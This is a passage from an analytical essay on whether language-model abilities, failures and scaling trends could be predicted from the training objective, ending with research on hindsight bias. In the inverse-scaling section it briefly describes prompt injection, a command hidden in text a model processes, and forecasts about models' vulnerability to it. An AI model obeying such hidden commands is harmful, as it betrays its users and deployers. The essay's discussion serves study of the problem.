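Web text is a mixture of pages that differ in language, subject and format, and the opening of a page gives a good idea of what will follow. It is less obvious that predicting web text would teach a model to use solved examples. A page of worked sums would help, because every answer on it follows the same rule, but few pages list movie reviews that each end with the word "positive" or "negative". Nobody could have worked out from the derivation alone whether the web contained enough text with examples that follow a shared rule.

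The derivation also does not establish that training will find the adaptive rule. Ortega and colleagues call this "a very strong assumption". The coin rule is easy to find because it depends on a single number. In the worst case, every possible history calls for a different prediction, and the number of histories grows exponentially with their length. Text is somewhere between these two cases.

The best possible predictor has no particular size, so we can't infer from the argument how large a real model must be to learn in context. Log loss counts every word equally, and following a pattern of solved examples may improve predictions on only a tiny fraction of words. A small model might predict better overall by using its limited capacity for grammar and common facts.

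How well a model will learn in context also depends on the exact mixture, which nobody can write down for the web. If every possible bias were equally common among the coins, instead of just 90% and 10%, the best prediction after three heads would be 0.8 rather than 0.899.

A prompt may also come from a source the mixture does not contain. Suppose a predictor trained on the two biased coins reads tosses of a fair one. Whenever heads are ahead by two, it will put the chance of heads at 0.89, and it will never settle on 0.5 however many tosses it sees. It has learned to recognize the two coins but not to estimate a coin's bias. The derivation is therefore a better explanation of how a model could recognize a familiar kind of task from examples than of how it could learn a new one.

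### The GPT-3 experiment

By early 2020, researchers had found that log loss falls along a smooth curve as language models grow. Brown and colleagues argued that a model that learns from its prompt must already have absorbed many skills, so it was "plausible" that in-context learning would also improve strongly with size. They called this a hypothesis and tested it by training eight models, the largest of which is GPT-3. The models ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and each was trained on 300 billion tokens of text.

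They then compared prompts with no solved examples (zero-shot), one example (one-shot), and as many examples as would fit, typically between 10 and 100 (few-shot). These are some of GPT-3's scores.

| Task | No examples | One example | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing stray characters from a word | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Restoring a word with rotated letters ("lyinevitab") | 3.7% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
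| Restoring a word spelled backward | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% |
| Answering trivia questions | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Answering questions from the WebQuestions set | 14.4% | 25.3% | 41.5% |
| Answering difficult school science questions | 51.4% | 53.2% | 51.5% |
| Completing analogies from a college entrance exam | 53.7% | 59.1% | 65.2% |

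Examples helped most in the artificial word puzzles, except for reversed words, which GPT-3 could hardly ever restore. In school science, examples made almost no difference. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4% with examples, no better than guessing, and several rewordings of the prompt didn't help. After seeing the score, the researchers suggested, perhaps correctly, that a model that reads only from left to right may be bad at comparing two passages.

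The effect of size was just as uneven. Given examples, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers with 100% accuracy and three-digit numbers with 80.2%. The next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got about half of the two-digit sums right and less than 10% of the three-digit ones. When the task was to predict a passage's last word, solved examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 percentage points but raised GPT-3's by 10, so a forecaster who had tested only the smallest model would have concluded that examples reduce accuracy.

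GPT-3 was also far behind the best fine-tuned systems on many tasks. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, it averaged 71.8 with 32 examples per task, while the best fine-tuned system averaged 89.0. BERT-Large, a much smaller model fine-tuned on the tests' training data, averaged 69.0.

Memorization can't explain much of GPT-3's arithmetic. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of their three-digit addition problems and found only 17. The model also made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which would be unlikely if it were reproducing memorized answers. The researchers were less sure whether it had learned anything new from its prompts. They thought it might well have learned the word puzzles from scratch, but must have learned to translate during training and needed the examples only to recognize the task. They left the question open for most other tasks.

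As with GPT-2, the hypothesis and the results for GPT-3 came out in the same paper. Its list of contributions says that Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish "initially predicted that a giant language model should show continued ...", but doesn't say when. The scale of the training run is indirect evidence that they were sincere. GPT-3 took several thousand petaflop/s-days to train, compared with tens for GPT-2, and a company would be unlikely to spend that much without expecting a better model. Still, "continued gains" is a modest prediction. It doesn't specify gains from examples in the prompt, and it would have been true even if GPT-3 had scored 40% on three-digit addition instead of 80%.

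### What readers made of it in 2020

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay dated May 28, 2020, the independent writer Gwern Branwen described GPT-3's results as a surprise to most people, himself included. He was surprised that such a large increase in size had not run into diminishing returns (Branwen, 2020). The summary at the top of the essay also says that the deep learning revolution "has begun as foretold". A person can think that somebody foretold an event and still be surprised by it, but readers who remember only the first remark will think GPT-3 was much less predictable than readers who remember only the second.

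Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger who had used GPT-2 a great deal, argued that same week in *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* that GPT-3 was just a bigger GPT-2 and that everyone already knew bigger models were better. He was also skeptical about the in-context learning. In a chart of SuperGLUE scores, most of the improvement came from the first example and later ones added little, which he wouldn't have expected from a model that was gradually working out a task.

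He made a similar point about arithmetic. GPT-3 might have learned to add from its training text, in which case examples should hardly matter once it knows what the task is. That would be like recognizing one of the two coins. Or it might be able to learn any formal system from examples, which would be much more remarkable, and more like estimating the bias of a new coin. To find out which, he proposed testing the model on arithmetic with made-up rules.

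A commenter asked Nostalgebraist what he would have predicted for a model with 175 billion parameters, and suggested that if he had no clear answer, his review was only hindsight bias. He replied that he would have extended the existing trends and expected better text prediction, better scores with and without examples, and a large remaining advantage for fine-tuning. These predictions were broadly correct, but he wrote them after reading the paper. The commenter objected that nobody could have predicted the scaling curves for individual tests.

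Both of them had a point. The GPT-2 paper had already shown scores rising with model size on several tasks, so anyone could have predicted that larger models would do better. How much better was harder to predict, and Nostalgebraist himself said that the biggest surprise was how large a model had to be before it could do arithmetic from examples. He had also thought of few-shot prompts as a scientific demonstration, and later wrote that he had not realized OpenAI regarded them as a practical way to use a model.

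Other readers saw the GPT-3 paper as confirming a forecast. One wrote that the GPT-2 paper had predicted that scaling up the same design would produce more impressive and general abilities. Another said they had believed this without quite feeling it, and that their confidence that language models would keep scaling had risen from roughly 60% to 90%.

Yudkowsky's remark that Dario Amodei had made something like an advance prediction of GPT-3's abilities fits this record fairly well. Amodei co-wrote both the GPT-2 and GPT-3 papers, so he was well placed to expect the result. But the GPT-3 paper credits the prediction of continued gains to Kaplan and McCandlish, and outsiders can't grade a forecast by Amodei without a dated statement of what he expected.

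### Later explanations

Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, applied the argument about mixtures to data more like text. They assumed that each document has a hidden concept that governs which words follow which. A model that predicts such documents well must infer the concept as it reads, and it can infer the concept shared by the examples in a prompt in the same way. A prompt made of unrelated examples strung together looks unlike any training document, but the researchers proved that the inference can still succeed under certain conditions. They also trained small models on artificial text of this kind, and both recurrent networks and transformers (the type of network behind the GPT models) learned in context.

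This is a retrodiction, published a year and a half after the GPT-3 paper. It partly connects the coin example to prompts, but the researchers built the hidden concepts into their artificial text, so their experiment can't show that web text has the same structure.

*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) examined what kind of data in-context learning requires. The researchers trained networks on sequences of labelled handwritten characters and varied the statistics of the data. In-context learning appeared when the same characters tended to recur within a sequence, and when there were many different characters, most of them rare. Words in natural language are distributed in a similar way. For instance, a name that is rare overall may occur a dozen times in one article.

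In these experiments transformers learned in context but recurrent networks did not, even though both had the same objective and data. But recurrent networks can learn in context, as those of Hochreiter, Ortega and Xie all did. The type of network seems to matter more when training merely rewards adaptation than when the task is impossible without it. Log loss alone gives no reason to expect this difference, since the best predictor is the same for both types of network.

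*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied components of transformers called induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and raises the probability of whatever followed it then. If "Mrs. Dursley" has already appeared, an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely the next time "Mrs." appears. Induction heads formed abruptly early in training, at the same time as the models became much better at using context. Removing the heads from small models damaged this ability. For large models, the evidence was mainly the coincidence in timing.

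"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. On this measure, large models had hardly any advantage over small ones once induction heads had formed. Large models already predict well by the 50th token, so they have less room to improve afterward. The GPT-3 paper found that larger models made much better use of examples, but it used a different measure. A forecast that in-context learning will "increase with scale" could therefore be right or wrong depending on the measure, and nobody had specified one beforehand.

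*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports the result that is hardest to reconcile with the derivation. Transformers trained on labeled characters for much longer than usual often developed in-context learning and then lost it, while the training loss continued to fall. The networks had come to rely on labels stored in their weights instead of the labels in the context. Each character always had the same label during training, so either approach could achieve a low loss.

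The coin example rules this out, because only the tosses in a new document reveal which coin produced it. When memory and context both contain the answer, log loss doesn't determine which one a network will use. Large language models evidently still learn in context after very long training, possibly because web text keeps introducing new names and unusual combinations, but an experiment on characters can't settle whether that is the reason.

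Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found a departure from the derivation in the opposite direction. They trained transformers on a fixed set of regression problems, in which the model has to infer a numerical rule from examples. The predictor with the lowest loss would recognize which of the training problems it was facing, like the predictor for the two coins. With few training problems, the networks did this and failed on new problems. Above a certain number, they learned a more general method than the one that minimized their training loss, and they solved new problems better than a perfect predictor for the training data would have.

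Two studies from 2025 try to explain why networks move between these strategies. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found that the strategy that replaces in-context learning still depends partly on the context and shares some internal components with in-context learning. The two strategies compete, but learning one also makes the other easier to learn.

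*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) is closer to objective-based prediction. It treats a network as a blend of two predictors, one that has memorized the training tasks and one that has learned the general rule, weighted by how well each fits the data and how simple it is. With a few fitted constants and no inspection of the weights, this account closely matched the outputs of small transformers throughout training. It also implied that the time taken to switch from generalizing to memorizing should grow faster than the number of tasks, which the researchers confirmed. Besides the objective, the researchers also had to assume that training favors simple solutions at first, and they worked with artificial tasks whose exact mixture they knew.

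### Grading four separate claims

Whether anyone predicted in-context learning depends on what "predicted" means. It could mean that the effect could be derived from the training objective, that someone had derived it, that someone had forecast it for language models, or that someone had forecast its size.

The coin calculation could have been done long before GPT-3, since it requires just log loss and elementary probability. But it shows only that the best predictor of a mixed body of text adapts as it reads. Learning a new task from ten solved examples is a much more specific behavior, and the results of Singh and Raventós suggest that the training objective alone doesn't determine it.

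Ortega and colleagues derived the general effect a year before the GPT-3 paper, so they did not fit their explanation to GPT-3's results. But the derivation added less to what people already knew than one might think from its date. Their report was a review meant to explain why existing meta-learning methods worked, and researchers had been building networks that meta-learn since 2001. Its most original contribution to this question was the argument that meta-learning could arise without anyone arranging for it.

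The forecast for language models deserves partial credit. Radford and colleagues identified the objective, the data and the resulting behavior, and their paper was public 15 months before GPT-3's results. But they called the idea speculation and gave it no probability. The condition of "sufficient capacity" also made it impossible to refute, because they could have blamed any failure on a model that was still too small. Once the GPT-2 results were out, a reference forecaster who only extended the trend would have expected much the same of GPT-3. The reasoning from the objective was most useful before those results, when it gave OpenAI a reason to run the tests.

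Nobody in this history forecast the size of the effect. When Brown and colleagues extended the log loss curve by two orders of magnitude in compute, it continued almost exactly as expected. But no one could convert a loss into a score on three-digit addition or the number of examples needed. Even someone who knew the 175-billion-parameter model's loss in advance could not have predicted from it that the model would add so much better than the 13-billion-parameter one.

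The objection that nobody predicted in-context learning is strongest for the years before 2018. Statistical models that predicted the next word had existed for decades, and deriving in-context learning from their training objective required no new mathematics. Yet neither the GPT-2 paper nor the GPT-3 paper credits anyone in its review of earlier work with predicting that training on text prediction alone would produce a model that could learn from its prompt. How much this should count against the method depends on how one scores a failure to ask the question.

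## Predictions that language models would fail

People have also predicted failures by reasoning from the training objective. Some predicted that models would lack a particular ability, a claim that a single success can refute. Others predicted that models would do worse at certain tasks as they grew. In *Climbing towards NLU*, the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) describe having GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals" five times in late 2019. It gave seven, six, ten and five, and once no number. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM", meaning any system trained only to predict text.

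### Learning meaning from text alone

Bender and Koller's argument for this claim has three premises. First, meaning is the relation between an expression and what its speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. Second, a model trained only to predict text receives only the expressions, which they call form. Third, form alone doesn't contain enough information to recover the relation, however much of it the model is trained on. They conclude that such a model cannot learn meaning.

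The first premise is a definition, and the second was true of GPT-2. Most of the dispute is about the third, which Bender and Koller support with a thought experiment. A brilliant octopus taps the telegraph cable between two islands and learns to predict how one castaway replies to the other. Then it cuts the cable and takes over his side of the conversation. It can manage small talk, and when the other castaway describes a coconut catapult, it can call this a cool idea without being found out. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has no idea what she means.

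The paper makes two claims. The first is that a text predictor lacks meaning as the paper defines it. No output could refute this, because it concerns how the system is connected to the world. The second is that such a system "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test." This claim is about behavior, but it is almost as hard to refute, since anyone can call a passed test insufficiently sensitive. The paper's two sample prompts, the sum and a plea for help with a bear, are much more useful for judging the prediction.

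Bender and Koller's claim about arithmetic failed within weeks. They consulted one of their web sources on April 15, 2020, and presented the paper in July. In late May, Brown and colleagues published GPT-3's arithmetic scores, including a perfect score on two-digit addition when the prompt contained solved examples. GPT-3 was a pure language model by Bender and Koller's definition.

They allow that an explicit cue, such as the "tl;dr" that prompts a model to summarize, might count as a signal beyond pure form. They could argue that the solved examples gave GPT-3 such a signal too, but a solved sum in a prompt is just more text.

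A second part of the paper makes this defense harder. Bender and Koller doubted that a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, could work out what a program does when it runs. Colleagues pointed out that the code includes unit tests, which pair inputs with correct outputs. Bender and Koller accepted that a system could learn from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to identify and interpret them. Sums on web pages also pair inputs with outputs, and GPT-3's developers had not equipped it to identify them.

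The bear prompt is harder to grade. GPT-2's suggestions included punching the bear with a stick before running to the store, and strapping the sticks to one's chest. A 2026 chatbot will give more usable advice, but this doesn't test Bender and Koller's claim, which they limit to systems trained only on text prediction. Developers also train chatbots on human judgments and other signals. Even a good answer from a base model would be ambiguous, because the model might be reusing advice about bears from the web without any grasp of what a stick is.

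Bender and Koller named one result that would seem to contradict them. Some translation systems learn from separate collections of text in two languages, without any paired sentences. Bender and Koller wrote that if these systems became as accurate as those trained on human translations, this would appear to show that a model can learn meaning from form. But they also offered another reading, that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. This reading is consistent with their definition, but it means that the philosophical thesis predicts very little about what a model will be able to do. They did make a definite prediction about arithmetic, which was wrong.

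### Errors that multiply

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a broader prediction. In slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, called language models that write one token after another "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". Suppose that each word has a probability e of taking an answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n words is correct is then

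(1 − e)^n

| Error rate per word (e) | Correct at 100 words | Correct at 1,000 words | Correct at 10,000 words | Length at which half are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically 0% | 69 words |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | 693 words |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 6,931 words |

Training can lower the error rate e, but making e ten times smaller only allows answers ten times as long with the same chance of being correct. At any fixed error rate, a long enough answer will almost certainly be wrong.

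Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, traces the most-cited version of the error-compounding argument to a position paper LeCun published in 2022. In May 2023, LeCun predicted that autoregressive language models would have a very short shelf life and mentioned five years, according to an attendee's notes, *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern* (2023). If he meant five years as a deadline, it falls in 2028.

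The formula depends on a model writing one word at a time, and would apply under any training objective. The objective is relevant because next-word training always uses text from the training data as the context, so a base model gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes. A defender of LeCun, in the discussion of *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, argued that long outputs therefore drift far from anything in the training data, where nobody should expect a model to do well.

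This concern is reasonable for base models, but it applies much less to models trained by reinforcement learning, because they are trained on text they generated themselves. Text can also be unlike the training data without being wrong. For example, a correct proof in odd wording is very improbable as web text.

Miranda accepts the algebra and identifies three assumptions behind it: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and a model can never recover from an error. LeCun's Harvard slide doesn't mention independence, but a version quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* does.

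The error rate is unlikely to be constant, because grammar and the preceding words almost determine many of the words that follow. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes one error rate for a few key words, where mistakes are more likely, and another for the rest. If a 1,000-word answer has 20 key words with an error rate of 1%, and errors elsewhere are negligible, the answer is correct 82% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every word had a 1% error rate. This advantage depends on the paper's assumption that the number of key words grows more slowly than the length of the answer. The assumption may fail for proofs, since a long proof may well have as many risky steps per page as a short one.

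There is good evidence that a model's errors are not independent, but some of it makes the outlook for long answers worse. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the numbers being multiplied. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) reports that models often got this digit wrong when they wrote out the whole answer, but were more accurate when the researchers supplied the correct earlier digits. One suggested explanation is that after writing something wrong, a model treats more wrong text as the likely continuation, as someone might expect from next-word training.

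In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025), models did repetitive tasks with one right answer at each step. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a certain length, then fell to zero faster than the formula predicts. The formula therefore underestimated accuracy on short sequences and overestimated it on long ones.

LeCun's argument depends most on the assumption that errors are permanent. Miranda suggests instead a model in which an answer can go off track and return. If each word has a 1% chance of taking the answer off track and a 10% chance of bringing it back, the answer will be on track about 91% of the time in the long run (0.10 / (0.01 + 0.10)), whatever its length. Miranda proposes testing which formula fits systems that use a verifier, a program that checks each step and lets the language model try again, but the post gives no results.

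Whether recovery is possible depends on the task. In a puzzle such as the Tower of Hanoi, where a player moves disks between pegs, one illegal move makes the whole solution invalid. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) applies LeCun's formula to such puzzles with an error rate of 5% per move, but notes that real errors may be correlated. At that rate, a model would solve five disks (31 moves) about 20% of the time and seven disks (127 moves) about 0.15% of the time.

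By contrast, someone who asks for a working program doesn't care how many mistakes the model made and fixed. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), a formal version of the argument, assumes that later words never undo an earlier error, so its proofs cannot settle whether models correct themselves.

### What longer tasks show

The most relevant measurements come from METR, a research organization that tests how long a task AI agents can complete. It measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and reports the length at which an agent succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put that length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction two months later lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of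 Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

Philosopher Toby Ord has given the best defense of the formula's general shape. His *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) argues that METR's earlier data roughly fit a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. On that assumption, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks will complete a quarter of two-hour tasks, 80% of tasks that take about 19 minutes, and 99% only of tasks that take less than a minute. So an agent with a long 50% horizon can still be seriously unreliable on much shorter tasks.

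Ord's model supports LeCun's claim that the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, but not his conclusion that language models are doomed. If failures follow Ord's model, METR's figures imply that the chance of failure per minute fell from about 18% for GPT-4 to between 0.2% and 0.3% for Claude Opus 4.5. LeCun's formula sets no lower limit on the error rate e, so it gave no reason to think that progress would stop before models became useful for long tasks.

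The decline also probably doesn't come from errors in individual tokens. Suppose an agent writes 50,000 tokens during a task and succeeds half the time. If one bad token could ruin the task, the error rate per token would have to be about 0.0014%. It seems more likely that agents make many mistakes and repair most of them, and that longer tasks contain more obstacles they can't get past. That explanation would also fit Ord's pattern.

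In his slides, LeCun recommends abandoning generative models, which include all models that write text word by word, and replacing most reinforcement learning with a different method of planning. The systems METR tested have made neither change, so their use of reinforcement learning and tools is not the major redesign he called for, though his defenders might say it is.

The slides also list things these models are not good for, including mathematics, planning and using tools such as calculators and search engines. The list described the models of early 2024, and it is a prediction only when combined with his claim that the design can't be fixed. The gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad are strong evidence against the entry on mathematics. His complaint that the models make up facts has held up better.

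### Getting worse with size

In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) hypothesized that training on text prediction teaches models to do some tasks badly, so that models score worse on them as they grow and their log loss falls. They ran a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, to find examples. Entrants submitted a task, an argument for its importance and results from GPT-3 models of different sizes. The organizers then tried the tasks on models from Anthropic and DeepMind that the entrants could not use.

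This was a good precaution, because a task that merely exploited a quirk of GPT-3 would probably fail on the other models. But the winning tasks are still highly selected. McKenzie and colleagues chose 11 of 99 submissions for third prizes of $5,000 each. They awarded no higher prizes, partly because many entrants had not shown that the failures would matter in practice.

The largest model in the contest had 280 billion parameters. In November 2022, Wei, Kim and colleagues tested the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*. The largest PaLM model had 540 billion parameters and used about five times as much training computation as the largest model in the contest. GPT-4 results for some of the tasks followed in 2023.

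| Task | What the model has to do | Suggested cause | PaLM's scores as size grew | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | End a famous saying with a different word | Strong prior | Fell, then rose | Below chance |
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence without fixing its typo | Strong prior | Fell, then rose | Not reported |
| Redefine | Use a new definition of a familiar symbol | Strong prior | Fell | Not reported |
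| Prompt Injection | Copy a command instead of obeying it | Strong prior | Fell | Not reported |
| Modus Tollens | Accept a valid deduction that people often get wrong | Imitation of human errors | Fell, then rose | Nearly perfect |
| NeQA | Answer a question containing "not" | Easier task nearby | Fell, then rose | Not reported |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures, not decimal places | Easier task nearby | Fell, then rose | Not reported |
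| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern | Easier task nearby | Fell | Mixed |
| Into the Unknown | Choose the fact that adds new information | Easier task nearby | Fell | Good |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not its result | Misleading examples | Fell, then rose | 100% |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation instead of copying an answer | Misleading examples | Rose | Nearly perfect |

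Only four of the 11 tasks still showed a steady decline with PaLM. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example to the prompt, performance on those four also became flat or turned upward. But the largest PaLM model still scored below the smallest one on Memo Trap, Resisting Correction and NeQA.

The first two suggested causes come most directly from the objective. A larger model has learned its training text more thoroughly, so it may rely more on that text when the prompt conflicts with it. For example, a Memo Trap prompt instructs the model to write a saying that ends in "heavy" and supplies "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models were more likely to continue with "fonder". The second suggested cause is that models imitate common mistakes in logic. TruthfulQA makes the same argument about popular myths.

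The evidence for the strong prior is better than the evidence for imitation. GPT-4 did worse on Memo Trap than every GPT-3 model, which fits McCoy and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 tended to replace an unlikely word with a likely one. Only one winning task, Modus Tollens, supported the derivation from imitation, and GPT-4 reversed the trend on it. Neither the trend nor its reversal is strong evidence, because the correct answer to every question was "Yes". A model with a slight general preference for "Yes" or "No" could score close to 100% or 0% without doing any logic.

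Distractors, the researchers' term for easier tasks that resemble the intended one, have less to do with the training objective. On a NeQA question about what a beagle is not, a small model guesses, a medium-sized model that has learned that a beagle is a dog picks "dog", and a large enough model takes the "not" into account. Wei and colleagues offered this explanation of the reversals as speculation and didn't test it. It fits accuracy that falls, falls and then rises, or stays at chance, because it doesn't specify how large a model must be to reach each stage. Performance on two of the four tasks with distractors was still getting worse at PaLM's largest size.

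McKenzie and colleagues sorted the winning tasks into the four causes after seeing the results, so the classification is largely hindsight. Their paper also came out after the PaLM reversals. They acknowledge that trends for imitation and strong priors seem hard to predict, because a larger model might learn when to rely on its prompt or might rely even more on its training.

McKenzie and colleagues made one forecast, that larger models would probably keep becoming more vulnerable to prompt injection. In such an attack, someone hides a command in text that the model is supposed to process. They reasoned that next-word training does not distinguish instructions from other text. The forecast was doubtful even then, because Wei and colleagues had already found that PaLM's results on a prompt injection task improved at the largest size once the prompt contained an example. McKenzie and colleagues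 also acknowledged that special markers in the training text could reduce the problem.

### The same objective, the opposite conclusion

People sometimes argue that a model trained on human writing can't exceed human ability because it only imitates people. In April 2023, Yudkowsky drew the opposite conclusion from the same training objective in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He asked readers to imagine a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The person who wrote the list could choose the primes and multiply them, which is easy. A model reading from left to right sees the product first, so it must factor the product to predict the next number. No one knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to do this when the primes are large.

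More ordinary text is also hard to predict. The results section of a scientific paper depends on what happened in an experiment. A writer may spend an hour on a verse that the model has to predict one word at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each word. Predicting a person's mistakes can take more skill than making them. Yudkowsky concluded that the training task is harder than being a human, so the objective does not limit models to human-level ability.

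He is right that the training penalty keeps falling as predictions improve, with no threshold at the ability of the people who wrote the text. But he admits that GPT models won't learn to factor large numbers, and the same doubt applies to his other examples. Critics of the post compared the situation to a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in unbreakable code. Perfect play would require cracking the code, but a player who guesses at random still wins a third of the time, so we can infer almost nothing about an actual player's skill from the difficulty of perfect play.

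People disagree even about how to describe the trained model. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* preferred janus's term "simulator", meaning a model that can generate many kinds of text by repeatedly sampling from its own predictions. The same training objective has led people to describe the model as an imitator, a predictor or a simulator, and to draw different conclusions about its limits.

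Yudkowsky's post is hard to grade because it gives no date, model size or test score. AI systems now surpass most people at mathematics, but this is weak evidence for the post because developers also trained those systems by reinforcement learning to get right answers. Clearer evidence would be a base model that did better than the people whose writing it had learned to predict.

His argument and the argument for inverse scaling can both be correct, because they concern different stages of improvement. Suppose the saying about absence appears 100,000 times in the training text, and ten of those come after an instruction to write "heavy" instead of "fonder". A model that ignores the instruction does best by always giving "heavy" a probability of 0.0001. Its total loss, in natural logarithms, is then about 102, with 92 from the ten special cases and 10 from the ordinary ones. A model that uses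 the instruction could reduce this total almost to zero.

The best possible predictor would therefore avoid the trap. But a saving of 102 is tiny when spread over trillions of tokens, and a growing model may first memorize the saying and only much later learn when to depart from it. Yudkowsky's derivation is about the end of this process and the strong-prior derivation is about the middle, but neither includes an estimate of how large a model has to be to get from the middle to the end.

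Someone choosing between two such derivations before the evidence is in therefore needs information that the objective doesn't supply. She could search public web text to see how often the relevant instructions occur, or train small models on text in which she controls that frequency and see when the behavior changes. The people who proposed the derivations could also name a model size at which they expect different scores. If nobody can do any of this and the derivations are equally plausible, she can only extrapolate from the trend in existing models. But extending the contest's downward curves to the largest PaLM model would have given the wrong direction for seven of the 11 tasks.

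## How memory and selection flatter the record

Before a result comes in, it can be hard to choose between two derivations with opposite conclusions. Afterward, one of them seems obviously right, and people may believe they favored it all along. A record of predictions can look better than it was because people misremember their own forecasts, recall their successes more readily than their failures, present later hypotheses as earlier ones, and choose after the fact which objective, data or training stage explains a result.

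### Misremembering a forecast

In 1972 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students in Israel to estimate the chances of 15 possible outcomes for each of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union. One was that Nixon would meet Mao at least once. Some time after the trips, they asked the students, without warning, to recall their estimates or reconstruct any they had forgotten. The students then marked which events they believed had happened.

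*I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) reported that about two-thirds of the students erred mostly in the flattering direction, remembering higher probabilities than they had given for what had happened and lower ones for what had not. For events the students believed had happened, the share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months, but for events they believed had not happened, it was only 57%.

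Those percentages count students. To measure how far the students' memories moved, Fischhoff and Beyth fitted lines to the median recalled probabilities. By these lines, a student who had given an event a 20% chance would remember giving it about 61% if she thought it had happened and about 20% if she thought it had not. The figures are rough because some of the medians came from five or fewer judgments. But the students clearly remembered finding the outcomes less surprising than their original estimates implied. They believed that 10% of the events they had called impossible had happened, but that hardly any of the events they remembered rating below 30% had.

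Fischhoff also studied what people who made no prediction beforehand think they would have predicted. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, reprinted from 1975) describes experiments in which students read a 150-word account of a little-known event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Four other groups did the same after reading that a particular outcome had occurred, which was false for three of the groups.

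| Outcome of the war | Average estimate, outcome unknown | Average estimate by students told it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions with four stories, which allowed 24 such comparisons. The estimate was higher in all 24, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In a second experiment, he told students the outcome but asked them to answer as if they didn't know it, and the average rise was still 9.2 points. In a third, students who knew the outcome guessed how students who didn't know it had answered, and their guesses were too high by an average of 8.7 points. A reader today who asks what an informed person should have expected of GPT-3 in early 2020 faces much the same task as the students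 in the third experiment.

Later reviews found a smaller effect than the fame of hindsight bias might suggest. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and called the overall effect small, with a correlation of 0.17. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations. The two results are close, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations when the groups are equal in size. With a difference of 0.39 standard deviations, a typical person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 65% of people who don't. Both reviews found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, so the effect for real events is probably below these averages.

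Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a success with 890 people in 2021 and two failures, in 2024 and 2025. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* reports that the 2021 project also replicated a related experiment from 1977. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022) found the bias both when people recalled their own estimates and when separate groups estimated with and without the outcome. The effect is probably real, but it is an average, so it cannot show that a particular person has misremembered.

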